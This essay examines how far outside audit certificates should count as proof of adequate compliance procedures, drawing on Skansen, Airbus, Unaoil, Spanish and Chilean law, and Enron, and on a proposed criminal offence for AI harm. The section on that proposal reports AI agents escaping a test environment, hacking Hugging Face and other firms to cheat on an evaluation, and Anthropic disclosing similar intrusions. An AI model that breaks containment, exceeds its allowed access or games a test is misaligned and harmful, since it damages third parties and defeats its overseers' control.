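# Third-party audit certificates as proof of adequate AI safety procedures

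## The legal defence and what an audit certificate says

An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it does a specified wrong, such as paying a bribe, unless the organisation can prove that it had taken proper precautions. The United Kingdom introduced this model for bribery in 2010 and later extended it to tax evasion and fraud. O'Sullivan (2025) notes in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* that Australia and Malaysia have their own versions. The argument that the precautions were good enough is called the procedures defence, and in most of these cases it is the only defence worth raising.

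A company that may one day need to show in court that its procedures were adequate has a reason to get an auditor to vouch for them in advance. "Auditor" here means any outside body that examines a company, its systems or its products and reports a conclusion, such as an accounting firm, a certifier or a testing laboratory. If the conclusion is favourable, the company can bring the certificate to court. How much the certificate should help its defence now matters to AI developers too, because some writers want a failure-to-prevent offence for serious harm that AI systems cause.

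### What each side has to prove

The model exists because companies are hard to convict. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and English courts traditionally looked for it in someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". In a large firm, the employee who pays the bribe is rarely that senior.

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, a company is guilty if a person associated with it (someone who performs services for it) bribes another person to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. The company is guilty even if nobody at the top knew of the bribe. It has a defence if it can prove that it "had in place adequate procedures designed to prevent" such conduct.

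The prosecution has to prove the bribery beyond reasonable doubt, as the Ministry of Justice explains in its guidance for companies, *The Bribery Act 2010* (2011). It does not need an earlier conviction of the person who paid, according to the official Explanatory Notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* (2010). The company has to meet the much lower civil standard, the balance of probabilities, by showing that its procedures were more likely than not adequate. If jurors find the evidence on the procedures evenly balanced, they should convict, because the company has not met that standard.

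Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* takes the same approach to fraud. It covers only large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The fraudster must intend to benefit the organisation or a client they serve on its behalf. The defence is worded differently, and requires the organisation to show either that it had "such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect" or that it was not reasonable to expect any. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries a fine.

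Under section 199, the court looks at the procedures as they stood when the fraud took place. A certificate describes them on the day, or over the period, that the auditor examined. If the fraud took place eight months later, the company needs other evidence to cover those eight months.

The Ministry of Justice gave two reasons for allowing a defence even when a company's precautions have failed. First, no set of procedures can stop every bribe, and the Act does not aim to bring the full force of the criminal law down on a well-run company over an isolated incident. Second, the defence gives companies a reason to build procedures. One bribe therefore cannot be enough to show that the procedures were inadequate, or nobody could ever use the defence.

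### R v Skansen Interiors

A jury first considered the defence in *R v Skansen Interiors* and returned its verdict on 21 February 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction*, 2018). The company's defence lawyers, Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, give the fullest account of the case in *The Jury is Out on Compliance*.

Skansen refurbished offices, mostly in London, with about 30 staff in one open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts together worth £6 million. It then paid £10,000 in two instalments to a project manager at the firm that had invited the bids. The invoices came from a separate company and described surveys and drawings that nobody produced. Senior managers involved in the scheme approved the invoices. When someone questioned why the invoices were charged to those projects, the same managers had the accounts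 team move them to an unrelated overheads code.

A new chief executive joined Skansen in January 2014, was uneasy about the managing director's explanation, and opened an investigation. The company had no anti-bribery policy, so the chief executive wrote one. Within days of agreeing to it, the managing director tried to push through a third payment, of £29,000. Skansen stopped the payment, dismissed the managing director, reported the matter to the police and handed over its documents, including some that may have been legally privileged. The Crown Prosecution Service still charged the company, although it was by then dormant and had no assets.

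At trial the company argued that such a small firm did not need elaborate controls. It had general policies on honest dealing, one of them on a laminated card on the office wall. Several people had to approve each invoice, its contracts prohibited bribery, and it had caught the largest payment. The prosecution replied that nobody had been in charge of preventing bribery, that the company had not trained its staff or checked that they had read the policies, and that it had changed nothing when the Bribery Act came into force. Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) highlights that prosecutors also treated the company's new 2014 policy as an acceptance that its old arrangements were deficient. The jury convicted. The judge imposed an absolute discharge, the only sentence available because the company had no assets.

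The case settles little, because juries give no reasons and the judge offered no view on what "adequate" means. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* finds a "high bar" in the lawyers' submissions and in a prosecutor's later remarks, neither of which is binding. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the conviction sets any precedent.

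The Skansen case is useful for thinking about certificates, though none featured in the trial. An outside certifier visiting Skansen in 2013 would have asked for the things the prosecution later found missing: a specific policy, a responsible person and training records. Skansen could have supplied all of them and earned its certificate, but that might not have stopped the bribes, which went through because the people with authority to approve invoices were part of the scheme. A certifier who checked that the approval system existed and that staff followed it could have found no fault with it.

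O'Sullivan argues that English judges do look beyond such paperwork, perhaps too far. The evidence comes from a series of deferred prosecution agreements, in which the prosecutor suspends a charge while the company meets agreed terms. A judge must approve each agreement. Standard Bank, which settled in 2015, had anti-bribery policies and committees when about $6 million went to a Tanzanian partner company as an alleged bribe. The judge found that the policies were unclear and that the bank had not reinforced its training effectively. Airbus, which settled in 2020, held an anti-corruption certificate. O'Sullivan concludes that procedures count as adequate only if they have a demonstrable effect on offending, and worries that judging them after the event makes the defence of little use.

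A House of Lords committee had considered the same danger in 2019. It thought so strict a reading very unlikely, because any judge would tell the jury to take the surrounding circumstances into account. O'Sullivan points out that the Skansen jury received no such direction. The worry is fair, but the settlements are weak evidence for it. A company that settles stops arguing its defence, so the judges in those cases never had to decide how good a procedure must be to count as adequate even though it failed.

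### What the official guidance offers

British officials have dealt with outside assurance in three documents. None of them gives a company much to lean on.

In the only paragraph on the subject in its 2011 guidance, 6.4, the Ministry of Justice says companies might consider external verification of their anti-bribery procedures, and some may be able to obtain certified compliance with an independently verified standard. It warns that certification may not mean the procedures are "adequate" for every purpose under section 7. The Ministry does not explain why, but the reason is probably that the rest of its guidance ties adequacy to the risks of the particular business. People drafting a standard for thousands of companies cannot foresee every company's risks, such as those from an agent it hires in a particular country.

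The Home Office (2024) says in its guidance on the fraud offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, that a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it complies with the regulations that apply to it. Its example is packaging waste, where accredited recyclers issue notes recording the tonnage they have recycled. If someone issues fraudulent notes, a company in that trade cannot simply cite the recycling regulations. It must have checked whether its processes under those regulations would prevent the fraud, and fixed them if not. Even strict compliance with the guidance is not a safe harbour for a company that has ignored unusual risks it faces.

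The Home Office says that supplying a defence "is not the purpose (or a by-product) of an audit" of company accounts, so such an audit alone can never be enough. It says that compliance with the UK Corporate Governance Code, which requires boards of leading listed companies to review their controls, "may contribute" to the defence but is not sufficient. Companies may commission an outside review of their fraud procedures or review them internally. Best practice is only that the people who test the prevention plan should not be the ones who wrote it.

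In one example, a testing company's overseas laboratory manager falsifies efficiency results so that a British manufacturer's heating appliances qualify for a government grant. The testing company could itself face prosecution for failing to prevent fraud, because the manager works for it and meant to benefit its client.

The latest document is the November 2025 guidance on evaluating compliance programmes from prosecutors at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). The SFO accepts that isolated failures do not inevitably make procedures inadequate, but warns that having policies and controls proves little, since many companies have them. Its staff will ask how policies "translate into conduct on the ground", and a programme must be more than a "paper exercise". They can compel documents and interview witnesses as well as use what the company volunteers. Audits have a modest role in the guidance,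 as one way for a company to check periodically that required approvals were really given. The SFO treats audits as part of the programme it will inspect, and a favourable audit report does not remove the need for that inspection.

### A proposed offence for AI harm

No country is known to have a failure-to-prevent offence in force for harm that AI systems cause. The clearest proposal for one is *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, an August 2026 article by Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser who is now a research fellow at ERA Cambridge.

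Slabe starts from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm, in an effort to cheat on the test. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but no offence squarely fits here because an AI system is not a legal person and existing rules on corporate guilt require a human being with a guilty mind.

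Under the proposed offence, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, which matters because the July incident involved no public release. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm.

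Slabe models the AI offence on section 199, but replaces the requirement that somebody first commit fraud with a requirement that the prosecution prove harm. The prosecution would not have to show that a machine's behaviour met the mental elements of a crime like hacking.

Slabe argues against convicting AI developers whenever the harm occurs, even if the technology is very dangerous. The main reason is that a conviction condemns, and condemning a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would make condemnation mean less. American law is similar in that the Supreme Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to regulatory and public welfare offences with modest penalties. A rule that convicts careful and careless developers alike would also deter some worthwhile work. Society loses little if strict rules discourage some transport of nuclear waste, which serves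 a single purpose, but AI has much wider uses. Slabe adds that a strict criminal offence would be politically messy to pass. Slabe is still sympathetic to strict liability in claims for damages, and would allow it for regulatory breaches such as releasing a model without a required audit.

The defence is the least developed part of the proposal. Slabe writes of "reasonable precautions" in one place and "all reasonable care" in another, and the difference could decide a case against a developer that skipped one cheap safeguard. Slabe also does not assign any status to an outside auditor's certificate. But the article describes a prosecution as "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public", which would be hard to reconcile with letting a certificate settle the matter before the evidence was heard.

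### Four things called an audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four different exercises, and a favourable result means something different in each.

In a financial statement audit, an accountant checks whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead a reader. The accountant samples transactions, tests some controls and gives an opinion. A clean opinion, meaning one with no reservations, concerns the accounts, and the company's other procedures only where they affect the figures.

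A management-system certificate covers an organisation's processes. The certifier compares them with a published standard, such as ISO 37001 for preventing bribery or ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, and looks for written policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, training records and internal reviews. The certificate is not a finding that the organisation's product is safe or that nobody there has paid a bribe.

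A product conformity assessment compares a product with legal or technical requirements. In the European Union, private certifiers known as notified bodies do this for many higher-risk products before the manufacturer may apply the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. This comes closer to assessing safety, but only to the extent that the requirements cover it.

A technical evaluation is a set of tests on an AI model. Evaluators might measure whether the model can break into a simulated network, or how much it helps someone who wants to build a weapon. They learn what one version of the model did on those tasks, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time, but they may learn almost nothing about the company.

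At least three of the four could miss the kind of incident that worries Slabe. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions from environments that had been left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". A financial auditor would have no reason to look at a test environment. A management-system certifier might find a written rule that staff must seal test environments, a named person in charge of it and full training records, all genuine, and still miss the misunderstanding. An assessor of the finished product might never see an internal run with the safeguards turned down.

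Technical evaluators could provide the most evidence, and that evidence could hurt the company. If they had reported that the model tends to cheat and to look for ways out, the developer would have known of the risk, and a jury would want to hear what it did next. A clean evaluation suggests that the model was unlikely to misbehave, but the defence depends on what the company did in case it was wrong about that.

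The first thing to establish about any certificate is its scope: which systems, sites, period, documents and questions the auditor agreed to examine. The second is how thoroughly the auditor examined them.

Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for a high, though not absolute, level of confidence, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the accounts give a true and fair view." Limited assurance involves much less work, mostly questioning management and checking whether the figures look plausible. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong." An auditor who had looked at very little could honestly write the same sentence, so limited assurance is weak evidence for a company that carries the burden of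 proof.

In "reasonable assurance", the word "reasonable" describes the auditor's confidence, while in section 199 it describes the company's precautions. An auditor can therefore have reasonable assurance that a company followed its written procedures exactly, even if those procedures are unreasonable. Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage that a court could compare with the balance of probabilities. Management-system certificates and technical evaluations usually don't state a level of assurance, so a court would have to work out how thorough the examination was from the days spent on site, the access given and the samples checked.

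### Four effects a certificate could have in law

Even if the certificate covers the right procedures at the right time, a legislature could give it any of four legal effects. Which is best justified depends heavily on how certificates have performed in practice. The differences are easier to see if we suppose that the company in Skansen had held an anti-bribery certificate in 2013.

If certificates were conclusive proof, Skansen would have produced its certificate and been acquitted. The prosecution could not have rebutted it with the invoices or the missing training records. The certifier would in effect have decided the question of guilt more than four years before the trial, without knowing about the bribes.

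Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would treat the procedures as adequate until the prosecution proved otherwise. For every certified developer, this would move the burden of proof back to the state. Slabe wants the burden on the company because the company holds the evidence. The difficulty of the prosecution's task would depend on how the presumption was drafted, since disproving adequacy beyond reasonable doubt is far harder than showing only that it was unlikely.

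In Britain today, the certificate would go to the jury as one item of evidence among others, because neither section 7 nor section 199 gives certificates any special status. Skansen's lawyers would have relied on the certificate, and the prosecution would have asked what the certifier examined and whether anyone had thought about invoices that the managing director approved.

The weakest effect is mitigation, where the certificate would have no bearing on guilt but a judge could count it when setting the fine. According to the SFO, the English sentencing guideline already treats a company as less culpable if it made some effort to prevent bribery, though too little for a defence. The guideline does not yet cover failure to prevent fraud, but the SFO expects similar factors to apply. Prosecutors also weigh a "genuinely proactive and effective" compliance programme when they decide whether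 to charge, so a certificate might help a company avoid prosecution. Mitigation would not have helped Skansen, which had no assets to fine and so already had the lightest sentence a judge can pass.

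## Anti-bribery certificates in criminal cases: Airbus, Spain and Chile

Unlike Skansen, Airbus had a chief compliance officer, approval committees, written anti-bribery policies and an outside company's certificate for its anti-bribery programme. In January 2020 it nevertheless agreed to pay almost €991 million to settle five counts under section 7 of the Bribery Act, and parallel French and American settlements took the total above €3.5 billion. Sharp (2020), the judge who approved the British settlement in *SFO v Airbus SE*, noted that the British payment was more than double the total of all criminal fines paid in England and Wales in 2018.

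### A certificate of design

Airbus sold many of its aircraft with the help of "business partners", outside agents who earned a commission when a sale went through. An agent who stands to make millions from one order may be tempted to share the money with whoever places the order. To guard against this, Airbus required checks on every agent before appointment and listed warning signs. A central committee, whose members at various times included the chief financial officer and the chief compliance officer, had to approve the agents.

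In late 2012 Airbus hired a private company to review its anti-bribery programme. A few months later the company awarded Airbus a certificate "for the design of its anti-bribery compliance program", according to the agreed *Statement of Facts Prepared Pursuant to Paragraph 5(1) of Schedule 17*. Neither court document names the certifier. It was probably ETHIC Intelligence, an agency specialising in anti-corruption programmes, because EADS, as Airbus was then called, announced that the agency was starting an outside assessment and expected first results by the end of February 2013.

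In the same announcement, EADS reported another favourable review, by the accounting firm PwC. EADS had asked PwC to look into some of a whistleblower's claims about GPT, a British subsidiary that worked on a Saudi contract. PwC said that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that GPT had made improper payments, which is the wording of limited assurance. It added that the group now had a strong compliance regime. GPT pleaded guilty to corruption in 2021.

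An auditor tests the *design* of a control by asking whether it would work if people followed it, and tests its *operation* by checking real cases from a particular period to see whether they did. Suppose the rule is that nobody may pay an agent until the committee has seen a report on who owns the agent's company. The rule is sensible, and a certifier could approve its design after an afternoon of reading. But to find out whether the committee saw a truthful report on a particular agent in 2013, the certifier would have to pull the file and check it against outside evidence.

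Airbus's certificate covered only the design of its anti-bribery program. JD Supra's *Airbus Settlement*, a commentary on the case, finds it unclear whether the certifier made a robust assessment or took Airbus's word.

The dates would have been a problem for the defence too. The five counts run from 1 July 2011 to 1 June 2015, so the certificate came more than a year after the period began, and the conduct continued afterwards. In 2013 Airbus took on, through a straw company, the wife of a person involved in SriLankan Airlines' aircraft purchases. Airbus employees offered the straw company up to $16.84 million, of which it received $2 million. The agent had gone through Airbus's approval process.

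### How the approval committees failed

The committees approved agents based on what their colleagues told them. Sharp found this information incomplete, misleading or inaccurate about how Airbus had found the agent, how much it had promised to pay, who would really receive the money and why a project made business sense. Some committee members knew about the wrongdoing or took part in it. As at Skansen, a certifier who checked only that the approvals were in order would have found nothing wrong.

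In the sale of military transport aircraft to Ghana, a control worked but helped little. The proposed agent had no aerospace experience and was a close relative of a senior elected official who had a key say in the purchase. After the agent's company applied in May 2011, Airbus commissioned an outside report on it, as its procedures required. The report arrived in September and covered the possible family tie and the risk of breaking the international convention against bribing foreign officials.

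In October, a group of Airbus employees discussed the problem by email. Two of them were senior and one worked in compliance. The group agreed to send the money through a Spanish company that was already an approved agent, and to pretend it had done the work. The Spanish company had never worked for Airbus in Ghana. It passed the money on, and the agent's share was about €850,000 more than the maximum commission Airbus had declared in the sales contract.

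A certifier reviewing the design a year later would have seen a rule requiring outside reports on agents. If it had also checked the Ghana file, it might have found the report and taken it as a sign that the system worked.

Airbus's arrangements also had weaknesses that a certifier could have seen on paper. SMO International, the department that managed the agents, was responsible for their contracts and payments and also for assessing the risk that they were corrupt. The central committee had trouble meeting every month, so it set up subcommittees in which that department's head of operations played a leading role. For divisions other than commercial aircraft, the committee delegated approval to the same person, who could sign alone until 2013, after which a compliance officer also had to sign. That change may have resulted from the certifier's review, although the court documents do not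 connect the two. Either way, a certificate of design is not strong evidence even about design unless the certifier asks who controls the people who do the checks.

Questions about particular deals began to expose the scheme. In late 2013 the central committee asked SMO International how much it expected to owe third parties, and in February 2014 top managers learned of commitments unknown to the committee. Internal auditors then examined the committee's work and found significant breaches of policy. In October 2014 Airbus froze payments to agents on the commercial side, which stopped a further $55 million that employees had offered in connection with orders from the airline AirAsia.

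UK Export Finance, the government body that supports British exports with loans and guarantees, asked Airbus why it had hired an agent for the Sri Lankan sale who had little aviation experience and lived outside Sri Lanka. Airbus gave untrue answers in February 2015 and withdrew its application for finance the next month.

No jury considered the certificate, because the case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement. Airbus accepted in the agreed facts that it had not had adequate procedures. The judge mentioned the certificate once in the judgment, before observing that "serious weaknesses" had existed all the same. A company in Airbus's position has reasons to settle that are unrelated to the strength of its defence, such as the effect of a conviction on its business in other countries.

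The case is therefore good evidence of how a certified programme can fail, but not of how often, because companies whose certified programmes prevent bribery do not appear in judgments.

### Unaoil and the arsonist

Unaoil, a Monaco company that helped Western firms win oil and gas contracts in countries such as Iraq and Libya, lied to its certifier, whereas the people who lied at Airbus lied mainly to their own colleagues. Unaoil's clients needed some assurance that their agent was honest, and TRACE International, an anti-corruption organisation that checks intermediaries, had certified it.

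In 2016 journalists reported on leaked Unaoil emails, in which bribes were allegedly called "holidays" and a one-day holiday meant $1 million. Two of the company's top executives, Cyrus and Saman Ahsani, pleaded guilty in March 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Executives Plead Guilty for Roles in Bribery Scheme Involving Foreign Officials*, they had conspired from about 1999 to 2016 to pay millions of dollars to officials in nine countries, and had also caused evidence to be destroyed. Saman Ahsani was sentenced to a year and a day in prison in January 2023, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse's *Enforcement Action Dataset*.

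TRACE's president, Alexandra Wrage, told Raconteur that TRACE had revoked Unaoil's certification because the company had made material misrepresentations during the review. She compared the review to certification against a fire safety standard, which may identify risks but cannot guarantee that there will be no accidental fire, and "certainly doesn't provide protection against an arsonist".

This is a fair defence of TRACE. A private body cannot search offices or compel a bank to hand over records, so it must rely largely on what the applicant provides. But the comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a certificate in court. Someone who pays a bribe usually does so deliberately and wants to hide it, so in Wrage's terms nearly every bribery case is arson. The company has to show that it took adequate steps against lying, and a review that assumes honest answers is little evidence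 of that.

The TRACE certificate could matter more to Unaoil's clients than to Unaoil. A client could say that checking for the certificate was one of its own precautions, and a court might give the client some credit for that. But the client would have to show that it believed the certificate. The Justice Department described multiple companies as part of the conspiracy, and any company that knew about the bribes could hardly claim that the certificate had reassured it.

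### What an ISO 37001 certificate covers

ISO 37001, the main international standard for anti-bribery programmes, exists partly because of the British defence. The Bribery Act gave companies a reason to want proof of adequate procedures, and in 2011 the British Standards Institution published BS 10500, a standard for such procedures. ISO 37001 replaced it in 2016, too late to be the basis for Airbus's certificate. *Getting the most out of the ISO 37001 standard*, a study by the anti-corruption research centre U4, counts 898 organisations with certificates from accredited certifiers by the end of 2019. About a fifth were public bodies.

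"Accredited" means that a national body, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), has checked the certifier's methods and competence. UKAS (2026) set out what it expects of certifiers in draft guidance on the 2025 edition of the standard, which replaced the original. The new edition requires an organisation to promote an anti-bribery culture at all levels, covers conflicts of interest, clarifies the role of the anti-bribery function, and puts more emphasis on risk management and due diligence. It also includes the subclauses on climate change that ISO has added to its management standards generally.

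The initial audit has two stages. Before stage 1, the certifier should research the client independently, looking for bribery cases, sanctions and undisclosed political connections. UKAS warns that reading the application and the client's website is unlikely to be enough.

The auditors then use stage 1 to check whether the client is ready for a full audit. They confirm that the client has identified the bribery risks it could reasonably anticipate, the agents and other third parties who create those risks, and suitable controls. They also choose which locations to visit.

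In stage 2, auditors assess whether the system effectively prevents opportunities for bribery. They look at how the client has checked each agent and how it manages that agent afterwards, because most bribery prosecutions have involved intermediaries. They also interview staff and examine emails and other records. A major failing prevents certification. The client can still be certified with a minor failing, but must correct it before the next annual review. The certificate lasts three years, with a review each year, and then the full process starts again.

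A properly conducted stage 2 audit tests operation to some extent, so some anti-bribery certificates cover more than design, and an accredited ISO 37001 certificate should be better evidence than the one Airbus had. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, which sat on the British committee that worked on the standard, is more sceptical. In *But does it really work?*, it advises that a certificate means a programme of a certain design exists and "does not mean that the programme really works". To find out whether it works, the firm recommends substantive testing of transactions, which would show whether staff followed the process and whether they made the right decisions.

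The firm was writing about the 2016 edition, and the process UKAS describes is more demanding than the firm's summary suggests. But its doubt still holds, because auditors can examine so little. U4 reports that an audit takes from a few days to two or three months, with about half the time on site, and that certification costs €10,000 to €20,000. The number of sites auditors visit is the square root of the total, so they visit four sites in an organisation with 16. By contrast, the investigators in the Airbus case covered more than 1,750 agents, found warning signs for about 110, and could draw on over 30 million documents. They also had legal powers to demand bank records.

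A stage 2 audit might have caught the Ghana scheme, depending on what the auditor checked. The Spanish company's file would have shown an established agent that had already passed Airbus's checks. An auditor might have exposed the false story by noticing that the company had never worked for Airbus in Ghana and asking what it had done for its commission. But an auditor who only confirmed that the checks were on file would have been satisfied, and either auditor could have signed the same certificate.

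A certificate can also cover much less than its reader assumes, because a client may certify only one part of its organisation. An expert told U4 about a bank that certifies its purchasing department and then advertises the certificate without mentioning the limit, although its lending carries a greater risk of corruption. An accredited certifier ought to withdraw the certificate if a client advertises it this way. UKAS also requires certifiers to confirm that the activities or countries a client wants to exclude do not carry bribery risks that would undermine the system.

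Companies that want an easier audit can look for a certifier without accreditation. One expert recalled that a company's subsidiary offered good money for an ISO 37001 certificate without an audit, which the expert considered out of the question. A few weeks later, the company announced that it had its certificate, which an unaccredited firm had issued.

### Spain: evidence for the court to weigh

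In English law, the jury decides how much weight to give a certificate, and the only guidance is the Ministry of Justice's brief warning that certification may not be enough. Spanish prosecutors have addressed the question more directly.

Under article 31 bis of Spain's Penal Code, the *Ley Orgánica 10/1995, de 23 de noviembre, del Código Penal* (1995), a company can be guilty of certain crimes that its managers or staff commit on its behalf and for its benefit. Since a 2015 reform, it can avoid liability if it had a model of organisation and management, roughly a compliance programme, that meets certain conditions. For a crime by someone in charge, the board must have adopted and "effectively executed" the model before the offence, a condition quoted in Grant Thornton's guide for companies, *Modelos de organización y gestión*. The company must also have assigned an independent body to supervise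 the model. The offender must have got round the model by fraud, and the supervisory body must not have neglected its duties. If the company can prove only part of this, the court may reduce the penalty.

Under the Code, a company's model must identify the activities in which crimes could occur, set rules for making decisions, control the company's finances, oblige people to report problems and provide for disciplining those who break the rules. The company must also verify the model periodically and revise it after a serious breach or a major change in the business. The Code does not require an outsider to verify the model, and it gives a certificate no special legal effect.

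The Fiscalía General del Estado's *Circular 1/2016, sobre la responsabilidad penal de las personas jurídicas* (2016) tells Spanish prosecutors how to apply these rules. They may treat a certificate from an outside body as one additional sign that a compliance model is suitable. The certificate does not prove that the model is effective, and it cannot replace the court's own assessment. Clifford Chance's *The Spanish Public Prosecutor's Office's Circular 1/2016 on the criminal liability* (2016) points out that such circulars do not bind the courts, so this one has only persuasive value.

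The Ghana case shows why this position is sensible. The sale went through one of Airbus's Spanish subsidiaries, but the exemption came into force only after the bribes. If it had applied, Airbus could have argued that its employees evaded the controls by fraud, since they invented work by the Spanish agent. Airbus would also have had to show that the board had put the model into effect and that those supervising it had done their job, even though one of the people who agreed to the deception worked in compliance. A certificate of the model's design would not have helped to prove either point.

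Spanish lawyers disagree about who must prove whether a company's controls were adequate, and this could affect a certificate's value more than the circular does. Ayala González (2019), in *Responsabilidad penal de las personas jurídicas*, describes a conflict between the Supreme Court and the prosecution service over how to read the Code. Prosecutors hold that the company must prove its exemption, much as in Britain. In a February 2016 judgment, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court treated the lack of proper controls as part of the offence itself, which suggests that the prosecution must prove it. On that approach, a company needs only to raise a reasonable doubt about whether its controls were deficient, and a certificate too weak to establish a defence might still do that.

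### Chile: from certificates to periodic evaluation

Chile went further than Spain and wrote certification into its criminal law. Under Law 20.393 of 2009, a company could be guilty of bribery, money laundering or financing terrorism if the crime resulted from its failure to direct and supervise its people properly. It met that duty if it had adopted and implemented a prevention model before the crime. The law let companies have their models certified by external auditors, credit rating agencies or other firms registered with the securities regulator.

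The certificate had to confirm that the model contained the elements the law required: a prevention officer, the means and powers to do the job, and a prevention system. The certifier had to consider the company's size, business, income and complexity. Chile also treated individual certifiers as performing a public function for the purposes of its corruption offences, so a company that paid one of them for a favourable certificate could be guilty of bribing an official.

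This was an unusual attempt to make certificates trustworthy, but it addressed only corrupt certifiers. An honest certifier could still issue a certificate after checking little more than whether the required elements were present. The certificate was not conclusive either, because the law still required a company to have implemented its model, and the court could look at what had happened in practice.

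Law 21.595, the economic crimes law of 2023, removed the certification provisions. The new rules for companies took effect in September 2024. Under them, a prevention model counts as adequate only if the company has effectively implemented it and it addresses several matters seriously and reasonably, in proportion to the company's size and activities. One requirement is that the model provide for periodic evaluations by independent third parties and include a way to improve it based on their findings.

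The new wording suggests a weakness in the old, under which a company could get a certificate once, file it and produce it if a prosecutor called. Periodic evaluation gives a court better evidence of whether the prevention model was working when the crime took place, which is what the court has to decide. The 2023 law also expanded corporate liability from a short list of crimes to most economic offences and many environmental ones, and a single certificate for a model meant to prevent all of them would have been hard to take seriously.

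Companies in Chile still choose and pay outside auditors, but the auditors now produce evaluations instead of certificates. A useful evaluation contains criticisms, which a prosecutor may be able to use. If an evaluator reported in March that nobody was checking who owned the company's agents, the report would help to convict the company if it had done nothing by October. But if it had fixed the problem by May, it would have better evidence of a working model than a certificate with no criticisms.

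## Auditors paid by the company they audit: Enron and the Gujarat experiment

Most auditing follows the client-pays model, in which the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different one next time. Airbus hired the company that certified its anti-bribery programme, and companies in Chile still choose their own evaluators. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

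Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, is the best-known example of where this can lead. It was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited its accounts and given them clean opinions. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, of which $27 million was for consulting and the rest for the audit and any other work, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated in The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. The Department of Justice's later *Brief for the United States in Opposition* puts the year's total at about $58 million but does not break it down. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, so its outside auditors were partly checking their colleagues' work.

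### What Andersen's partners knew

Enron used separate entities to keep debts and losses off its balance sheet. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran the ones called the LJM partnerships and profited when they did business with Enron. Four others, called the Raptors, were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. But they depended heavily on Enron's own shares, so if the investments and the share price fell together, the Raptors could not cover the losses.

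Andersen's partners understood that this was risky. In February 1999 they gave the audit committee of Enron's board a one-page list of the company's main accounting issues, each of which they had rated high-risk in at least one respect. David Duncan, who led the Enron team, spoke from a longer list that the committee did not receive, on which he had written "we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) reproduces his note and Andersen's internal reviews for 1999 and 2000, which put Enron in the "maximum" risk category partly because of "form over substance transactions".

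On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, and whether Andersen was testing the deals well enough to understand them. A summary email described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling". The partners decided to keep Enron because they appeared to have the right people and processes to manage the risk. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, as Fox News (2015) reported from documents obtained by congressional investigators.

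Investors who read Andersen's opinion learned nothing about these doubts. A clean opinion is worded much the same for a cautious client as for one in the maximum risk category.

Some people inside Andersen objected. When some of the Raptors made sharp losses, Andersen's Enron team let Enron combine the results of all four, which hid the losses. Experts in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised on difficult accounting questions, considered this a "black and white" violation of accounting rules. On another occasion, Andersen removed a top accountant whose advice Enron disliked, for being "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude". These details come from the prosecutors' brief, which naturally puts Andersen in a bad light but cites the trial record for them.

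A separate mistake by Andersen made the collapse worse. It had recommended an accounting method for the Raptors that it later decided broke the rules, and in October 2001 Enron had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

A committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the committee linked $5.7 million of Andersen's fees to the partnerships. Andersen replied that the board was reviewing itself and shifting the blame. This objection had some merit, since Senate investigators, who had no such stake, concluded that the directors had known about much of the risky accounting and approved it.

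All 13 directors interviewed said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and the company's lawyers. A company using a certificate in its procedures defence would make a similar argument. The investigators rejected the argument because the directors had made little effort to check what they were told, and because Andersen had repeatedly warned them about the risks. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, had warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in writing that although many accountants had blessed the Raptors, "none of that will protect Enron" if the details became public.

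### The shredding and the trial

In June 2001 Andersen had already paid a record $7 million fine to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, over its audits of another client, Waste Management. The SEC had also ordered it not to break securities law again. After that, another damaging investigation could have been disastrous for the firm.

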